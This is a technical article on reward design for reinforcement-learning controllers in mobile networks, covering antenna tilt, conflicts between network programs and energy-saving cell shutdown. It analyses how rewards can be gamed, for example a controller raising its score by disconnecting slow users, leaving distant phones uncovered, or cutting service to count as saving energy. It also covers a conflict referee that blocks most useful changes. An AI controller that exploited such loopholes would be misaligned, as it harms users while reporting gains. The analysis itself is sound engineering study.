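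The group instead rewarded increases in the sum of users' data rates and subtracted a penalty when the changes were uneven. The resulting scheduler's median 5th-percentile data rate was 43 percent higher than that of the best conventional scheduler in the comparison, but its average rate was 11 percent lower. The penalty can also miss inequality between users, because it compares changes in their rates rather than the rates themselves. If a user at 2 Mbps and a user at 20 Mbps both gain 1 Mbps, the result counts as perfectly even.

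A reward based on the standard 5G counter protects slow users only if they wait for their downloads to finish. In the ten-user example, if everyone downloads a 100-megabit file and waits for it to finish, the tenth user's download takes 200 seconds after the change and the counter falls by 60 percent. If the tenth user gives up after 10 seconds both before and after the change, and the base station counts the partial download, the counter rises by 10 percent.

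### When the weakest user leaves the count

The table's last column shows missing-user bias, the distortion caused by measuring only users who still have service. The summaries that protect weak users best also show the largest false gains, because they give the most influence to the lowest value and so improve the most when it disappears. In the cell with 1,000 users, if the slowest 49 lose service and are no longer counted, the 5th percentile becomes the throughput of the user who was 97th from the bottom.

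When a user is disconnected, the choice of unit can determine whether the sum of logarithms rises or falls. Switching from Mbps to kilobits per second (kbps) adds 6.91 to each user's logarithm, and these additions cancel out only if the number of users stays the same. Here, the nine remaining users' gains add 1.26 to the sum in either unit. Losing the tenth user, who had 2 Mbps, subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, in Mbps and ln 2,000, or 7.60, in kbps. The total therefore rises by 0.56 in Mbps and falls by 6.34 in kbps. In Mbps, the controller can raise the sum by disconnecting any user below 1 Mbps, because that user's logarithm is negative.

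Designers can fix the count at ten and enter a lost user as zero. The arithmetic mean still rises by 14 percent. The geometric mean drops to zero however well the other nine are doing, so it no longer helps the controller tell a better setting from a worse one. Replacing the zero with a small minimum value avoids this. If a lost user counts as 0.01 Mbps, the geometric mean falls by 33 percent, and at 0.001 Mbps it falls by 47 percent. The minimum is a judgment about how bad it is to have no service, and designers should choose it as carefully as any weight in the reward.

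On a live network, the operator would first have to know that the tenth user exists. Simulators already have this information. Bouton and colleagues attached each of their 1,000 simulated users to the strongest cell and gave every one some throughput, however poor the signal. Yuan and colleagues averaged over all users who had arrived, including those still waiting for their first data. A reward can work well in a simulator because it includes users whom a live network's counters would leave out.

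### Below the threshold

A share of traffic above a threshold has both weaknesses. Mendo and colleagues measured their tilt controllers by such a share, with thresholds for signal strength and SINR. In the ten-user example, 2 and 0.5 Mbps are both below the threshold, so the drop doesn't lower the share. The share even rises slightly, because a slower user downloads less and so has less weight. A controller gets no reward for raising a user from 0.5 to 4.9 Mbps, but full reward for going from 4.9 to 5. If it has to choose, it gets the most reward by helping users just below the threshold and neglecting those far below it. A user without a connection produces no traffic, and so isn't counted in either the numerator or the denominator.

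*Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (Vannella, Proutiere and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation by KTH and Ericsson that combines a threshold with a cell edge that can move. The controller earns reward by reducing two KPIs: bad coverage in its own cell and the interference it causes in neighbouring cells. To calculate bad coverage, the software takes signal measurements from the most distant 5 percent of the cell, judging distance by signal travel time, and computes the share that fall below a fixed RSRP.

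Suppose the most distant 5 percent of measurements come from beyond 900 metres, and a steeper tilt cuts off everyone beyond 800. The cell edge is then calculated from phones closer to the mast. If their signals are strong enough, measured bad coverage and interference with neighbouring cells both fall, and the controller earns reward for both. This is a good result if a neighbouring cell picks up the distant phones, but the controller earns the same reward from these two KPIs if no cell does. The case is hypothetical, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Defining the edge by distance also leaves out people in basements or courtyards near the mast.

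### A complete chain in Bologna

Few published studies derive a reward from real phone reports. One is *Cellular Network Capacity and Coverage Enhancement with MDT Data and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Skocaj, Amorosa and colleagues (2022). The University of Bologna and the operator TIM collected reports from customers' phones in 26 square kilometres of northern Bologna, an area of city streets, motorway and farmland with 18 cells. They used the reports to build a simulated network and trained a controller in it to set the tilt of nine antennas. The work stayed in simulation, so no customer's service changed.

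Connected phones sent a report every five seconds. The group sorted the reports into small map squares and averaged the signal in each. It discarded squares that had too few reports or where no phone had detected at least three interfering cells. Both rules make the remaining data more reliable. But a square may have few reports because few people manage to connect there, and coverage holes are most likely to open in places with few neighbouring cells when a beam moves away. Skocaj and colleagues credit phone reports with "full state observability" compared with other data, but places where nobody connects can't appear on their map.

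They weighted each square by its number of separate connections rather than its number of reports, so that someone who stays connected for an hour does not outweigh someone who connects briefly. This makes the reward fairer among people who have service, but someone who tries to connect and fails still has no weight.

The reward is the estimated average throughput in Mbps minus a penalty for lost coverage. A square counts as uncovered if its RSRP is below −125 dBm, an extremely weak signal, or its SINR is below −6.4 dB. The penalty is zero as long as covered squares make up at least 99.5 percent of the total weight. Just below that level it is about 1, and it rises to 10 as coverage falls to 98 percent.

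The designers thus allowed the controller to leave up to 0.5 percent of the weighted area uncovered without penalty, which looks like a deliberate trade-off. The penalty at the lower end of the scale is harder to defend, because it stays at 10 for any coverage below 98 percent, making it the same for 80 percent coverage as for 97 percent. Even with highly variable simulated traffic, the controller's reward stayed at least 5.5 Mbps above that of the default tilts. The reward combines throughput and coverage, so this result does not show what happened to coverage alone.

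### What ordinary counters miss

People whose phones can't reach the network are the hardest to count. A base station can count a connection attempt that it receives but cannot complete, but it has no record of an attempt from a phone too far away to reach it. Suppose a cell receives 1,000 attempts an hour, 50 of them from its edge. Ten of the edge attempts fail and all the other attempts succeed, so the cell's success rate is 99 percent. If a change in antenna tilt then prevents all 50 edge attempts from reaching the base station, the cell receives 950 attempts, all of which succeed, and its success rate rises to 100 percent.

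The counters do include indoor users once they connect, but don't identify them as indoors. A phone in a basement 200 metres from the mast can report the same weak signal as a phone outdoors at the far edge of the cell. A flatter beam might help the distant phone but do nothing for the one in the basement, so the controller can learn little from the average of their signals about which way to tilt the antenna.

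Cell counters also don't measure the drain on phone batteries. A phone with a weak connection has to transmit at higher power, so its battery runs down faster. Phones do report their power headroom, the gap between their current and maximum transmit power, which roughly indicates this drain. A reward based only on the base station's electricity use omits both the battery drain and the carbon emitted to generate that electricity.

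A phone in a 5G coverage hole may also switch to another frequency band or an older network. Its owner still has service, though it may be slower. The 5G counters no longer include this user's weak signal, so their averages improve, while a 4G cell takes on more traffic. If the reward covers only the 5G cells, it rises when the controller shifts such users to 4G.

### What drive tests, phone logs and complaints can recover

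Operators traditionally check coverage with drive tests, in which engineers drive around with test phones and record the signal. These tests can reveal coverage holes where no customer has ever connected. But they are expensive, mostly cover roads, and show conditions only on the day of the test.

Mobile standards therefore include a feature called minimization of drive tests (MDT), which collects similar measurements from customers' phones. The phone reports in the Bologna study came from this feature. ETSI's *Radio measurement collection for Minimization of Drive Tests (MDT)* (2023) describes two modes. In immediate mode, a connected phone reports its measurements as it makes them. In logged mode, a phone that is not exchanging data stores measurements and sends them later. The log can include periods when the phone found no usable cell, with the time and, if available, the location.

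Phones also record failed attempts to connect, without instruction from the network. A 5G phone can store up to four such records, each with the cell it tried, its latest signal measurements and the number of consecutive failures. These records are probably the best available remedy for missing-user bias, because they include people who tried to connect and failed.

Phone logs still leave many gaps. Phone makers don't have to support logging, and the operator needs the customer's consent. The network can set up logged mode only while a phone is connected, so a phone that never connects can't start a log. The phone has to keep a finished log for only 48 hours, and it deletes the log when its owner switches it off. People often restart a phone that has no signal, which erases the record of the problem. A phone that logged poor 5G coverage and then moved to 4G does not make its log available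 to the 4G network.

The logs can also lack precise locations. ETSI requires detailed coordinates only if the phone already has them, partly because finding a position uses battery power. Satellite positioning often fails indoors, so the logs can be least precise where coverage is hardest to judge. Some phones can add an air pressure reading, which helps engineers estimate which floor a person is on.

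Even this kind of data can omit zeros. For 3G networks, the same standard calls for a throughput value for each user in each period, "except if the value is zero". Engineers who average the values they receive will overestimate throughput unless they add the omitted zeros back.

For people who do connect, operators can measure more than cell averages. 3GPP's *TS 28.558* (2025) defines throughput and data volume for individual devices. An operator could use these measurements to calculate a true 5th percentile across users and check whether the same people lose out after every change. The operator would have to store and process far more data, much of it personal.

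Complaints can come from people whose phones recorded nothing, and can describe problems that network counters don't measure, such as calls failing in the kitchen or a phone battery that no longer lasts the day. But many people never complain, and some blame their phone or change operator instead. By the time a complaint reaches an engineer, a controller that acts every hour may have adjusted the antenna tilt dozens of times, and it may be impossible to tell which adjustment caused the problem.

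## Antenna tilt: effects on neighbouring cells and on other controllers

Tilting one antenna changes signal and interference in several cells, but each cell has its own counters. Designers of a tilt reward therefore have to choose which cells' measurements to include and how to summarize them.

### Whose users the reward counts

*Online Antenna Tuning in Heterogeneous Cellular Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Balevi and Andrews, 2019) simulates a network in which each large cell adjusts its own tilt and beam widths. For every regular user in the cell, the reward adds log₂(1 + SINR), the data rate that the user's SINR can support, if the phone confirms that the transmission arrived, or a large penalty if the transmission fails. Each user also has a weight, which an operator could raise for users at the cell edge, but Balevi and Andrews set every weight to 1.

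With equal weights, the reward is a sum rate, so a large enough gain near the mast can outweigh a loss far away. Raising two nearby users from 10 to 12 dB increases the reward by more than it falls when a distant user drops from 8 to 4 dB, although the distant user's data rate falls by 37 percent. In the published test, the penalty protects the distant user only below 2 dB, at the very bottom of the range.

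The sum rate also excludes users in other cells, so the interference that the controller's antenna causes there does not reduce its reward. The controller first learns in simulation how neighbouring cells typically behave, which helps it predict the interference its own users will receive. Balevi and Andrews tested it on one cell with five users and reported the SINR gain there as a share of the best achievable gain. The share stayed at about 60 percent or more, but it would have been the same even if users in neighbouring cells had received worse service.

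The reward in the 2021 Ericsson simulation by Bouton and colleagues is the sum of the logarithms of the cells' average throughputs. Harm to a neighbour lowers that sum, but because every cell has equal weight, the sum can rise when users crowd into one cell. If two cells can each deliver 100 Mbps and each has 50 users, everyone gets 2 Mbps and the natural logarithms add up to 1.39. With 90 users in one cell and 10 in the other, the averages are 1.1 and 10 Mbps and the sum rises to 2.41, although 90 of the 100 users get 44 percent less throughput. A sum of logarithms over users would favour the even split, by 69.3 to 32.5. In practice, users who move to a more distant mast usually have a lower SINR, which limits the problem by lowering the crowded cell's average.

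Bouton and colleagues also reported the distribution of throughput among users in a 27-cell network. Their coordinated controllers, in which neighbouring cells exchange information before choosing their tilts, gave clearly higher throughput than the alternatives for users at the 20th percentile and above. For the slowest 10 percent, all the methods performed about the same. Coordination did not harm these users in this test, but it did not help them much either, as one would expect from a reward that gives them no extra weight.

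Another Ericsson simulation study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning* (Bouton, Jeong and colleagues, 2023), uses the average SINR of all users in the network as its reward. This includes every neighbour but leaves out load, so a user who has a cell to themselves counts the same as one who shares it with hundreds of others. The paper compares this reward with a local version that adds a cell's average SINR to the average for its neighbours. The controller with the network-wide reward did about 1 dB better, but it also used a different neural network design, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

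In their 2022 simulation, Vannella and colleagues weighted reductions in bad coverage at 0.6 and reductions in interference with neighbouring cells at 0.4. Their coverage figure has the moving edge described earlier, so it excludes phones that the cell has lost. Interference is the only effect on neighbours that the reward measures. If the tilted cell hands its distant users to a neighbour that reaches them poorly, the coverage term does not include their poor coverage. The reward also has no term for throughput or load.

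Some designers have given weak users explicit weight. *Joint Optimization of Coverage, Capacity and Load Balancing in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016), which does not use reinforcement learning, sets tilt, power and cell assignment to maximize a mixture of the average SINR and the worst SINR. This has not become standard. For example, *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) adjusts tilt to optimize users' data rate.

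### Ericsson's comparison with and without neighbours

The simulation by Mendo and colleagues at Ericsson comes closest to measuring what neighbour terms are worth. The reward has two parts. A metric M describes the state of a cell and its surroundings, and the reward is the relative change in M after each step:

M = 1 + 0.5 × (G + Gₙ − C − Cₙ)

reward = 1,000 × (M after − M before) / M before

G is "good traffic", the share of the cell's traffic with both an RSRP above −108 dBm and an SINR above 3 dB. C is the cell's congestion rate. Gₙ and Cₙ are the averages of G and C over the closest neighbouring cells, weighted towards those whose coverage overlaps more with the cell's own. If good traffic is 60 percent everywhere and no cell is congested, M is 1.6. Raising the cell's own good traffic to 65 percent without affecting its neighbours then gives a reward of about 16.

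Averaging the neighbours' losses can hide the total harm. If the cell gains 5 percentage points of good traffic while six equally overlapping neighbours lose 4 points each, the controller still earns a positive reward of about 3, even though the neighbours have lost 24 points between them. The local reward in the 2023 Ericsson simulation has the same weakness. Mendo and colleagues' formula, like any measure based on the share above a threshold, also neglects users far below the threshold and people without a connection.

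Each cell has its own agent, but all the agents share a single neural network, so each can use what the others have learned. An agent changes the tilt by at most one degree per step, which limits the damage from a mistaken prediction. The discount factor is zero, so each agent optimises only the reward for the current step.

Mendo and colleagues trained the agents on a simulated network of 57 cells, 21 of which the agents controlled. They then tested the agents over 300 episodes in a network of 273 cells, 183 of which the agents controlled. Antenna heights, distances between sites, carrier frequencies and traffic varied between episodes. The baseline was an expert system, a set of hand-written tilt rules. The table gives the average improvement after 20 steps.

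| Measure | Expert system | Learned, no neighbour terms | Learned, with neighbour terms | With neighbour terms, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good traffic | 16.3% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Traffic with good coverage | 13.3% | 14.7% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Traffic with good signal quality | 14.0% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 27.7% |

These are relative improvements, so a 31.6 percent gain would raise the share of good traffic from 50 percent to 65.8 percent. They are also measured against random starting tilts between 0 and 15 degrees, so an operator whose engineers have already tuned the network should expect much less.

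By these figures, adding neighbour terms to the reward made the gain in good traffic about 14 percent larger. The paper's text gives 70 percent for this comparison, but that number fits a different pair of columns, in which the learned controller without neighbour terms beat the expert system. Most of the advantage over the expert system's hand-written rules therefore came from learning, even when the reward ignored neighbouring cells.

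The exception is coverage, where the learned controller without neighbour terms beat the expert system by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 on signal quality. Mendo and colleagues suggest that it did well on quality because SINR already includes interference from neighbouring cells. But a cell's SINR includes only the interference it receives, and RSRP does not reflect interference at all. A controller without neighbour terms in its reward can raise its own cell's coverage share by tilting down and leaving the most distant users to another cell. If their signals are weak there, the other cell's share falls, and only a reward with neighbour terms includes that loss. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table.

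The two learned controllers differed in both their states and their rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward. Separating the two effects would take two more controllers, one that includes neighbouring cells only in its state and one that includes them only in its reward.

In a 2023 simulation by Bouton and colleagues, one controller had neighbouring cells in its reward but only its own cell's measurements in its state. It still beat a hand-written rule that pointed each beam at the middle of its cell, so a controller can do well without its neighbours' measurements if its reward includes those neighbours. Another controller had the same reward but also received raw measurements from up to five neighbours. It failed to learn properly in two of three training runs, probably because its neural network was too simple for so many inputs. Every controller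 in the study had neighbours in its reward, so the study does not compare rewards with and without them.

All the controllers eventually eliminated congestion, so it did little to distinguish them. In the episodes that began with congestion, the expert system took 7.7 steps on average to clear it, while the learned controllers took 4.7 without neighbour terms and 4.6 with them.

### Why continued learning made the results worse

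Mendo and colleagues let a copy of the controller keep learning on the test network. Its gain in good traffic peaked at 34.0 percent at step 14 and fell to 32.4 percent by step 20, though it still finished ahead of the frozen copy. During the decline, coverage kept improving while signal quality got worse.

The group suspects that the cause is oscillation around angles that were already good. Near the best angle, one degree either way makes little difference, so a small error in the predicted reward can determine which action an agent takes. The neural network then trains on many nearly identical outcomes and may lose what it had learned about badly set antennas. Any such loss affects every cell, because they all share one network. Neighbouring antennas also move in the same step, so an agent's reward depends partly on changes it did not make.

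This looks like a learning failure rather than specification gaming, in which the reward would have stayed high while service deteriorated. With congestion gone, the metric M depends only on good traffic in the cell and its neighbours, so when good traffic fell across the network, the controllers' reward fell too.

The formula could encourage oscillation if it were reused with a high discount factor. Each reward is a percentage of the previous value of M, so a drop followed by a full recovery earns more in total than no change. If M falls from 1.5 to 1.4, the agent loses 66.7 points, and when M returns to 1.5 it gains 71.4. An agent that weighted later rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones, with a discount factor above 0.93 in this example, could profit by alternating between the two settings. Mendo and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate loss counts and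 their agents have no incentive to start the cycle. A plain difference, such as Vannella and colleagues used in 2022, avoids the problem because the loss and the recovery cancel out.

The reward also has no penalty for moving the antenna. Each movement can shift users between cells, so an operator may well prefer a steady network to one that keeps changing for no benefit. Ignoring that preference would be a lesser fault in the reward, because it does not explain why good traffic fell. A small penalty for each change would discourage pointless movement near the best angle. Mendo and colleagues instead propose detecting cells in which the agent repeatedly keeps the same tilt or oscillates, and excluding their data from training. The live trial in Malaga had only eight rounds of changes, so it may have ended before any similar decline in good traffic could begin.

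### When two programs move the same boundary

None of these tilt rewards includes handovers, in which a phone switches from one cell to another during use. Vannella and colleagues note that tilting an antenna too far up causes unnecessary handovers, but their reward reflects this only indirectly, through interference. The omission matters more when a second program controls handovers on the same network.

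A phone normally hands over when a neighbouring cell's signal has exceeded its own cell's by a set margin for a set time, called the time-to-trigger. *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing these values. If the margin and time are small, a phone may switch cells and then switch straight back (a ping-pong), but if they are large, it may lose its connection before it switches (a radio link failure). The cautious setting in that study requires a 3 dB lead for 480 milliseconds. The fastest requires only 40 milliseconds and lets a phone switch to a cell that is up to 1 dB weaker. Operators can also move traffic out of crowded cells by applying a cell individual offset, which makes a cell count as stronger or weaker than it is.

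Tilt changes the signals that all these rules compare. Suppose two identical masts, serving cells A and B, stand 1.8 kilometres apart, and signals fade with distance as they do in Balevi and Andrews' simulation. A tilt program lowers A's signal near the boundary by 3 dB to reduce interference in B. The point where the two signals are equal moves about 80 metres towards A, and the phones in that strip switch to B. Because B is now crowded, a load-balancing program applies a 3 dB offset in A's favour, which moves the boundary back and returns those phones to A. B's signal is still stronger in the strip, so the phones' SINR is 3 dB lower than before either program acted. Both programs are rewarded, one for reducing interference and the other for evening out the load.

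Engineers call this an indirect conflict. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions for open radio networks. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they affect the same KPI through different parameters. In an implicit conflict, one program's changes worsen a KPI as an unintended side effect.

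Software can catch a direct conflict by comparing the programs' requests, but catching an indirect one requires knowing which parameters affect which KPIs. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024), using tilt and cell offset as its example, points out that these links depend on the situation and can change over time, so engineers may not know all of them before they install the programs. *QACM* (2024) describes a load-balancing program and a coverage program that both set tilt, and warns, based on analysis rather than a measured increase, that moving the handover boundary in this way could increase dropped calls.

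Such boundaries can greatly affect throughput in a live network, though the evidence concerns only how idle phones choose a cell. *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules for this choice on 15 cells of a Brazilian operator. Throughput per user in a cell differed by up to a factor of two, although the second set of rules served only 9 percent fewer users. Many of the rules are signal-strength thresholds, so a tilt that weakens a cell's signal by 3 dB has much the same effect as raising that cell's thresholds by 3 dB. The group also trained a controller in simulation to adjust the rules. Its reward combines total throughput, balance between cells and throughput per user, and the controller could not detect from any of these that an antenna had moved.

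### Measured conflicts

The clearest published counts come from an academic simulation in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023). The paper uses tilt and cell offset to explain the problem, but its experiment pairs a load-balancing program with a handover program. The load-balancing program changes the cell offset according to how full each cell is, while the handover program adjusts the margin and the time-to-trigger to prevent ping-pongs. Both programs therefore move the same boundary. They seem to follow fixed rules, so the experiment shows a conflict between goals rather than a fault in learning.

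The simulated network had one large base station and seven small ones. Adamczyk and Kliks first let both programs act freely, then gave priority to each in turn. When the two conflicted, the software rejected the request from the program without priority and blocked that program from making changes for a while.

| Result over 200 simulated seconds | No coordination | Handover program has priority | Load balancing has priority |
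|---|---|---|---|
| Average user satisfaction with data rate | 63.27% | 65.50% | 63.02% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 542 | 508 |
| Radio link failures | 204 | 204 | 217 |
| Handovers | 5,630 | 5,415 | 5,701 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,273 | 3,476 |

Giving the handover program priority worked better than no coordination on nearly every measure, but the differences are small. Ping-pong handovers fell by only 3 percent and still made up about 60 percent of all handovers. Either the conflict caused few of them, or the method missed most of the conflict. The fall from 547 to 542 blocked calls could easily be chance, since there is only one set of counts for each version and no error ranges.

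Putting load balancing first had a clearer downside, adding 13 radio link failures and 105 ping-pongs while preventing 39 blocked calls. In another simulation by the same pair, reported in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), giving the handover program priority cut handovers by over 7 percent but increased blocked calls, because the load-balancing program could no longer move users out of full cells. If a controller's reward counted only handover problems, it would increase despite the additional blocked calls.

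Fixed priorities don't adapt to the situation, so Adamczyk and Kliks later trained a reinforcement learning agent to approve, reject or slightly adjust each contested change. *ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) tests the agent in an academic simulation with 36 different placements of users, using a weighted count of ping-pong handovers, radio link failures and blocked calls as a penalty. Compared with no coordination, the agent lowered this penalty by 1.7 percent with few users, 5.1 percent with a medium number and 5.8 percent with many. Fixed priority for load balancing resulted in a higher penalty than no coordination at every traffic level.

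The referee achieved this largely by rejecting requests. In one medium-traffic run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined, it rejected every contested change to a cell offset, and in nearly 64 percent of conflicts it rejected all the requests. Its reward counts changes in ping-pongs, radio link failures and blocked calls, but not in throughput or user satisfaction. The reward can therefore increase when load balancing prevents a blocked call or a broken connection, but not when it only gives someone in a busy cell a faster download.

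Adamczyk and Kliks acknowledge that the referee may block useful changes. They attribute its caution to the reward weights, which an operator can adjust, so to that extent the caution is a chosen trade-off. But the training reward rescales radio link failures, blocked calls and ping-pongs and then weights them equally, whereas the final evaluation counts one radio link failure or blocked call as heavily as eight ping-pongs. If the evaluation reflects what the designers want, the training weights may be wrong and may make the referee block too many changes that risk a ping-pong.

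There is little evidence from real equipment. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists two earlier testbed studies of conflicts between xApps, one with a single phone and the other with three. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on conflicts between network programs and found few checks of whether a resolution had worked. They also found little research on conflicts between programs at different levels, such as an rApp that sets tilt every hour and an xApp that changes handover settings every second.

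### Compatible goals and shared rewards

*Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) calls a group of programs compatible if at least one state of the network satisfies all their goals. Programs that conflict over a parameter can still share control of it if they are compatible, and software needs to prioritise one program only when no such state exists. If two programs have incompatible targets, better training cannot satisfy both, and someone has to decide which users or costs matter more.

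*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) describes an energy-saving rApp and a load-balancing xApp that can oscillate indefinitely when each follows a short-sighted rule, even though a setting exists that would work for both. The tilt controllers with a discount factor of zero are short-sighted in the same sense. Bouton and colleagues found no benefit from a discount factor of 0.9 in their 2023 simulation, so short-sightedness did no apparent harm there, but the simulation did not include a second program with its own objective.

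Giving several controllers the same reward removes the conflict between their goals. Bouton and colleagues compared a single controller that set both tilt and transmit power in each cell with a pair of controllers, one for tilt and one for power, trained on one network-wide reward. The pair performed as well as the single controller. Both reached about the same average SINR as controllers trained on local rewards while using over 35 percent less transmit power. This would be harder to arrange with controllers from different vendors, who would have to agree on a reward and probably train their controllers together.

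A shared reward still requires choosing how much weight to give each goal. Bouton and colleagues' reward subtracts average transmit power from average SINR, with a weight that balances the two. They tried five weights for power between 0.05 and 0.5. The controllers learned to transmit at maximum power with the lowest weights and at minimum power with the highest. Weights of 0.15 and 0.2 produced power levels in between.

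## Power saving: energy saved against service lost

Lowering transmit power cut the electricity use of Swisscom's base stations by only 3.4 percent. Switching a cell off saves more, because the equipment draws power even when idle. But the cell's users then have to connect to another cell, and a reward for saving energy has to reflect the service they get there.

### How a cell sleeps and wakes

Power amplifiers use most of the electricity in a base station's radio equipment. *Energy Savings under Performance Constraints via Carrier Shutdown with Bayesian Learning* (Maggi, Mihailescu and colleagues, 2023), a Nokia study, describes an amplifier's consumption as a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with load. A sleeping amplifier draws much less than the fixed amount. For example, if two cells each draw 100 watts when idle, 200 at full load and 10 when asleep, they draw 240 watts together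 at 20 percent load each. If one sleeps and the other carries all the traffic at 40 percent load, they draw 150 watts.

The usual power-saving rule has two load thresholds. When the average load in a sector falls below the lower one, the base station switches off a capacity cell, typically the one on the highest frequency. It switches the cell back on when the load exceeds the upper threshold. The gap between the thresholds keeps the cell from constantly turning on and off. Before switching a cell off, the base station gradually lowers the cell's power, which pushes phones onto another carrier or site. The lowest-frequency cell normally stays on because its signal travels farthest.

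A cell takes longer to wake from a deeper sleep. The lightest of the four standard sleep modes takes 71 microseconds to enter and leave, while the deepest takes at least a second. A sleeping cell also measures no traffic, so the base station has to decide whether to wake it based on the load on other cells.

That load can be misleading because video apps request lower-quality video when data arrives slowly, as Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EchoWM*, an academic simulation. Suppose ten people each watch at 5 Mbps, and a carrier goes to sleep, leaving one that can deliver 30 Mbps. The apps each switch to 2.5 Mbps, so the remaining carrier is 83 percent full. If the upper threshold is 90 percent, the sleeping carrier stays off. The base station measures less traffic and no interruptions, but part of the energy saving comes from delivering worse video.

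### A reward with four parts

Bordin, Lacava and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving in Open RAN*, trained six controllers to switch 5G cells on and off in a simulated network. The study is academic, with co-authors from the network software supplier Mavenir. The simulated network has seven 5G cells, one 4G cell and 63 users. Every tenth of a second, each controller receives 85 measurements and chooses which 5G cells to keep on, out of 128 possible combinations. The training data came from about 3,000 10-second simulations in which random switching or hand-written rules controlled the cells.

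The reward adds up four terms for each cell and then subtracts a charge for the number of active cells:

reward = sum over cells of (w₁ × throughput − w₂ × energy − w₃ × failed users − w₄ × switching cost) − w₂ × active cells

Throughput is the amount of data the cell sends. Failed users are those with an SINR below −5 dB. The switching cost falls the longer a cell has been on, from 0.9 after a tenth of a second to 0.35 after one second and almost nothing after ten. Bordin and colleagues also rescaled the components by rank before weighting them. In the version they call "uniform", a value higher than 80 percent of the others becomes 0.8.

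Five of the six agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. The sixth was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The table compares all six agents with two hand-written rules and shows changes relative to keeping every cell on.

| Controller | w₁ throughput | w₂ energy | w₃ failed users | w₄ switching | Energy saved | Throughput lost |
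|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.10 | About 5.5% | About 20.4% |
| DQN | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | More than 4.3% | Less than 23.5% |
| PPO-2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| PPO-3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Less than PPO-2 | No figure |
| PPO-4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 19.3% | 46.2% |
| PPO-5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 13.6% | 34.0% |
| Static rule | – | – | – | – | 0.7% | 23.5% |
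| Dynamic rule | – | – | – | – | 4.3% | 27.6% |

The PPO-1 figures are calculated from its published margins over the two rules. The DQN limits are inferred from a statement that DQN outperformed the dynamic rule on energy and both rules on throughput.

PPO-2 lost more than half the network's throughput, and even PPO-1 lost a fifth. These losses are hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Bordin and colleagues describe the agents as "minimally impacting the user experience". They are more candid in the results section, where they state that saving energy requires sacrificing throughput.

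It is also hard to tell from total throughput which users lost service. Half the simulated users request about 20 Mbps each, and the other half request 0.75 or 0.15 Mbps. At these rates, the heavy users account for about 98 percent of demand, so most of the throughput lost under PPO-2 must have been theirs. But the light users could also have lost all service, since that would have reduced total throughput by only about 2 percent.

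### When carrying less traffic counts as saving

The 24.2 percent is based on calculated energy, not measured electricity. Bordin and colleagues calculate a cell's energy by multiplying the number of packets it sends by its transmit power. By this formula, an active cell that sends nothing uses no energy, although its equipment still draws power. Suppose a cell that sends 1,000 packets a second goes to sleep, and a neighbour with the same transmit power takes over its traffic. The calculated energy stays the same if the neighbour sends all 1,000 packets, but falls by half for that traffic if it can send only 500.

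The formula gives a saving of 0.7 percent for the static rule. In the training data, this rule kept one to three of the seven cells off, which should noticeably reduce the power drawn by idle equipment. If the tests used similar settings, the formula greatly underestimates the saving.

PPO-2's true electricity saving could therefore be larger or smaller than 24.2 percent. It switched off the most cells, and the formula leaves out the idle power this saved. But some of the calculated saving reflects data that users did not receive. PPO-2 also delivered 37 percent less data per unit of calculated energy than the network with every cell on, probably because users moved to more distant cells, where each packet carries less data because the signal is weaker.

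The penalty for active cells partly corrects the reward, because it favours switching a cell off even if all its traffic moves elsewhere. The reported savings remain uncorrected because they are calculated only from packets and transmit power.

Averaging power over only the active cells can hide an energy saving. In *PPO-EPO* (Ntassah, Dell'Aera and Granelli, 2025), a simulation study by the University of Trento and Telecom Italia, the reward favours lower average power per cell but leaves sleeping cells out of the average. Suppose 12 cells draw 200 watts each. One switches off, and the other 11 take over its users and draw 205 watts each. Total consumption falls from 2,400 to 2,255 watts, but the average rises from 200 to 205, so the power term penalizes a real saving.

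If the cells are identical, their average power can fall only if the network cuts the total number of spectrum slices it uses by more than a twelfth. A controller could do this by reducing interference or by serving less traffic. Ntassah and colleagues, however, limit how far average throughput may drop. They gave power a weight of 0.6 and performance 0.4, and accepted that some shutdowns reduced throughput locally. They chose that trade-off, unlike the fault in the power average.

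### Identical weights, different behaviour

PPO-2 lost more than twice as much throughput as the DQN agent, even though both had the same four weights and the same rescaling. The weights alone therefore cannot explain PPO-2's behaviour.

With these weights, the throughput and energy terms can cancel out. If a cell's throughput and packet count both fall from the 80th percentile to the 50th, the agent loses 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points for throughput and gains 0.12 for energy. The penalty for active cells then favours switching cells off, and only the lightly weighted penalties for failed users and for switching discourage it. An algorithm that optimized this reward well might switch off many cells, as PPO-2 did.

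The DQN agent may have been milder because of its training method, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the training data. The hand-written rules that supplied much of that data kept at least four cells on, so the method would have discouraged the agent from going much below that number, whatever the reward.

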